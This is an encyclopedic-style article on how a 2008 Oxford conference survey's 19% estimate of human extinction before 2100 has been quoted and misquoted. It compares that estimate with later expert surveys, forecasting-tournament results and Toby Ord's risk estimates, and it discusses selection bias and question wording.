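In a LessWrong discussion, a commenter wrote that those who completed the survey gave humanity "a mean 79% probability of surviving this century". Sandberg and Bostrom published only medians, and their median extinction risk of 19% implies an 81% chance of survival. The commenter may have subtracted wrongly or seen an average somewhere else. The two-point difference hardly matters, but calling the figure a mean could mislead readers, because the mean risk could have been well above 19%.

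Rhys described a survey of various risks and wrote: "Taken together, they give a 19% chance by 2100." The 19% was the answer to a separate question. Readers who mistake it for a total might subtract the 5% for AI and conclude that the other risks add up to 14%, which the survey does not support.

Some citations present the answers of a few volunteers as expert opinion. A writer for Vice attributed the 19% to "a 2008 survey of experts". This is more misleading than false, since Bostrom had also used the word "experts", but without "informal" or "conference", most readers will picture a proper sample of a profession. The LessWrong commenter went further, introducing the figure with advice to "defer to the judgment of experts". Somebody replied that the respondents were mostly experts on a single risk, and that nobody is an expert on the future in general.

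In 2018, Rhys presented the survey's 19% figure as part of a current estimate, writing "Right now, I say ~10% or 5-19%". Even with no new information, the figure should have fallen slightly, because humanity had survived ten of the 92 years to 2100. If the risk was spread evenly, the remaining risk was 1 − 0.81^(82/92), or about 17%. The larger problem was that the respondents in 2008 could not have taken account of the next decade's advances in AI or gene editing.

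The appendix by Beard and colleagues describes the survey's predictions as having no time frame, a mistake that Aird noticed. It probably arose because the survey report gives the date 2100 in its opening sentence and in the last row of the table, but not in the rows for the individual risks. In his spreadsheet, Aird attaches his correction to those individual risks and not to the 19%. The mistake makes the respondents look more optimistic than they were, because a 5% chance that AI ever causes extinction is a milder forecast than a 5% chance that it does so before 2100.

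### Why people kept quoting it

In the 2020 post that introduced his database, Aird thought that most of his readers had probably already seen an extinction estimate from the survey, and he believed it had influenced his own change of career. His first explanation for why an informal, twelve-year-old questionnaire had such an effect was that the topic was very important and people had few other sources. An FHI employee who replied to Rhys in 2018 could not think of any others.

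Aird then found the list of estimates compiled by Beard and colleagues. He had never seen most of them quoted, but he still thought his explanation was roughly right. Beard and colleagues were more critical, finding that researchers on existential risk often rely on claims from badly applied methods although more robust estimates exist. They are right about natural disasters, for which better estimates existed, such as Ord's calculation in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* that all natural risks together are very unlikely to exceed 1 in 300 per century. But Aird's explanation is right for extinction from any cause. Apart from the survey and Metaculus, almost every estimate of total risk in his spreadsheet comes from a single author, and several have no deadline or concern some other outcome.

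Aird worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even when there is little reason to trust it. He offered readers a blank version of his list so they could write down their own estimates first. He expected Ord's newer figures to be repeated in the same way for another dozen years. He also warned that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates. A later estimate close to 19% is therefore weak confirmation of the survey's result if the person who made it already knew that result.

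Despite these problems, the survey can still be cited as evidence of what some well-informed people thought in 2008. Aird suspected that expert estimates, despite their faults, were more accurate than what most people would come up with themselves, though he was not sure, because research on forecasting gives grounds for doubting experts. A citation can also include the main caveats without becoming much longer. "In an informal questionnaire at a 2008 Oxford conference, perhaps a dozen participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100" is eight words longer than Vice's full statement of the result.

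## What later surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Since 2008, researchers have put similar questions to thousands of people. Most of these questions used a different outcome or deadline, and many covered only AI. The question most similar to the one that produced the Oxford survey's 19% comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts gave a median of 6% for human extinction by 2100 and skilled forecasters gave 1%.

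### Questionnaires to people already worried

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term questions about AI at places such as FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He did not specify a time frame. The median of the 44 responses was 30%.

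In the same year another group of researchers asked 75 people, several of them from the same organisations, for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10%, a third of Bensinger's, even though the definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI and so should have produced a higher figure. One possible reason is that MIRI staff, whose median was 70%, made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, against 1 of 43 in the other survey. But leaving out MIRI, and everyone who gave no affiliation, only lowers Bensinger's median to 26%. The answer formats also differed, as Bensinger asked for a number while the other group offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

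The closest modern counterpart to the Oxford questionnaire dates from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees allowed their answers to be published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

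That is higher than Oxford's 19%, but it covers more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a much greater danger, so the summit's median for extinction alone could have been lower than Oxford's. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by central figures in the same circle, and then polled them. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The lectures at Oxford raise the same problem for the 2008 survey.

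No published answer from the summit was below 5%. People who came to a public event at Harvard were more worried still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts their median estimate before the event between 40% and 60% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI. The question came, with small changes, from a survey of AI researchers whose median was 5%.

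### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that survey. The group has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*, and the newest published figures are from autumn 2023.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people, about 15% of those they contacted. They gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random:

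- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.
- The chance of the same outcome within the next 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, from 655 answers.
- The chance that it happens because people cannot control advanced AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, from 661 answers.

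The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The 2022 respondents gave the same pattern of answers, again with medians of 10% and 5%. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to picture, an effect close to the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom suspected in their own figures.

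The 5% matches the Oxford median for superintelligent AI but is a less pessimistic forecast, because it covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has either no deadline or a deadline more than twenty years after Oxford's.

Selection bias is a smaller problem here than it was at Oxford. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find from six publication venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. The overall median therefore doesn't depend on people with a strong interest in the subject, though they may have raised the mean.

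Some people dispute that the survey reflects what the field thinks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that effective altruism's interest in speculative scenarios distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This complaint is about priorities, and could be right even if the 5% probability were correct. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those contacted took part, and that the London team excluded about a fifth of the completed forms.

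The two results may also be compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a more likely problem. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The report gives no probability of extinction. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The wording of the two surveys differs too much to measure a change in opinion.

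### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a form of structured elicitation, with 169 people. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 of them as experts and 80 as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons, read other people's and could revise their forecasts. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

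The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, almost the same outcome as in the 2008 survey. The institute counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median estimate was 6% among experts in the relevant fields and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

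The groups were furthest apart on AI. In an overview written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, which is 1/200 of the Oxford median for engineered pandemics.

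Few participants changed their minds during the months of debate, so the lower figures did not come from the debate. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format as much as the subject. They debated in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore a poor test of whether better conversation would bring the two groups closer together.

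Two findings bear on which group to believe. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear weapons. The evidence about these dangers has little in common, so a general disposition to expect catastrophe, of the kind Rayner described at Oxford, probably explains part of the pattern. People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates for every risk. The institute is testing whether people with that skill are also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody will know for decades.

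The third finding weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6%. That case rested mainly on the superforecasters' record of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. However, accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

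In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023. Their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment did not change, so neither group would necessarily give higher figures for AI now.

### Ord's estimate and the Cambridge review

The survey's 19% has most often been cited alongside a personal estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%. He estimated the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and said the numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude.

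Ord's total is similar to the Oxford median, according to a 2025 review of research on human extinction published by Cambridge University Press. But Ord took part in the 2008 conference, so his estimate is hardly independent. His total also covers catastrophes that leave some people alive.

According to the review, the strength of the evidence varies greatly from one risk to another. The data on natural dangers are fairly good and put their probability extremely low. The evidence on AI, engineered diseases and technologies not yet built consists of little more than experts' subjective judgements, and the review says Ord's estimates can reasonably be regarded as partly guesswork. It describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, though a world recovering from one would be less able to survive the next disaster.

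One estimate in the review provides a rare check on the 2008 medians. It uses the long survival of early humans to put the annual chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% over the 92 years to 2100. The Oxford median for natural pandemics alone was 0.05%, roughly five times that limit. Modern societies may be more fragile than bands of hunters, as the review notes, but they also have medicine. The Oxford respondents still seem to have overestimated the risk for which history offers the most evidence.

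### Comparing the results

| Source | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | Around a dozen conference participants | Extinction before 2100 | 19% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI questions | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intend, no deadline | not asked | 30% |
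| Second 2021 survey | 75 people in similar work | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | not asked | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts (89 took part) | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (80 took part) | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | not asked | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | not asked | 5% |
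| Summit, 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | not asked |

All the figures are medians except Ord's. The steep fall in the "any cause" column after 2008 and the rise by 2026 need not mean that fear of extinction changed, because each row comes from a different group of people and several rows cover a different outcome. A deadline of 2100 is also 92 years away in the first row but 74 in the last. The AI Impacts series is the only repeated measurement, and it was flat between 2022 and 2023.

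The estimates differ less in how they rank the risks than in how large they judge them to be. Ord, the tournament's experts and its superforecasters all put AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, as the Oxford respondents had. They agree less about engineered pandemics, which Ord thought far more dangerous than nuclear war and the superforecasters thought less dangerous.

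Selection probably explains much of the difference between the summit or the Harvard audience and the AI researchers. The Harvard comparison comes closest to isolating its effect, because the two groups answered almost the same question. Their medians differed about tenfold. But the Harvard organisers had added a condition about AI development going "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

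Selection bias explains less of the gap between Oxford's 19% and the tournament experts' 6%, because those experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap may come from nanotechnology weapons. The Oxford respondents gave these a median of 5%, but the weapons had no comparable place in the tournament, which was about AI, biology and nuclear war. The 2008 survey had only a dozen or so answers, so chance could explain much of the rest.

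The way people write down a small probability may matter more than any of this. In a related experiment, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI in different formats, and Grace and colleagues report that answers were nearly a million times lower when people saw example odds for rare events. Experts and superforecasters are more used to such numbers and would probably shift less, but nobody had tested this when the tournament's results came out. The Oxford respondents gave percentages, and few people asked for a percentage think of writing 0.0001.
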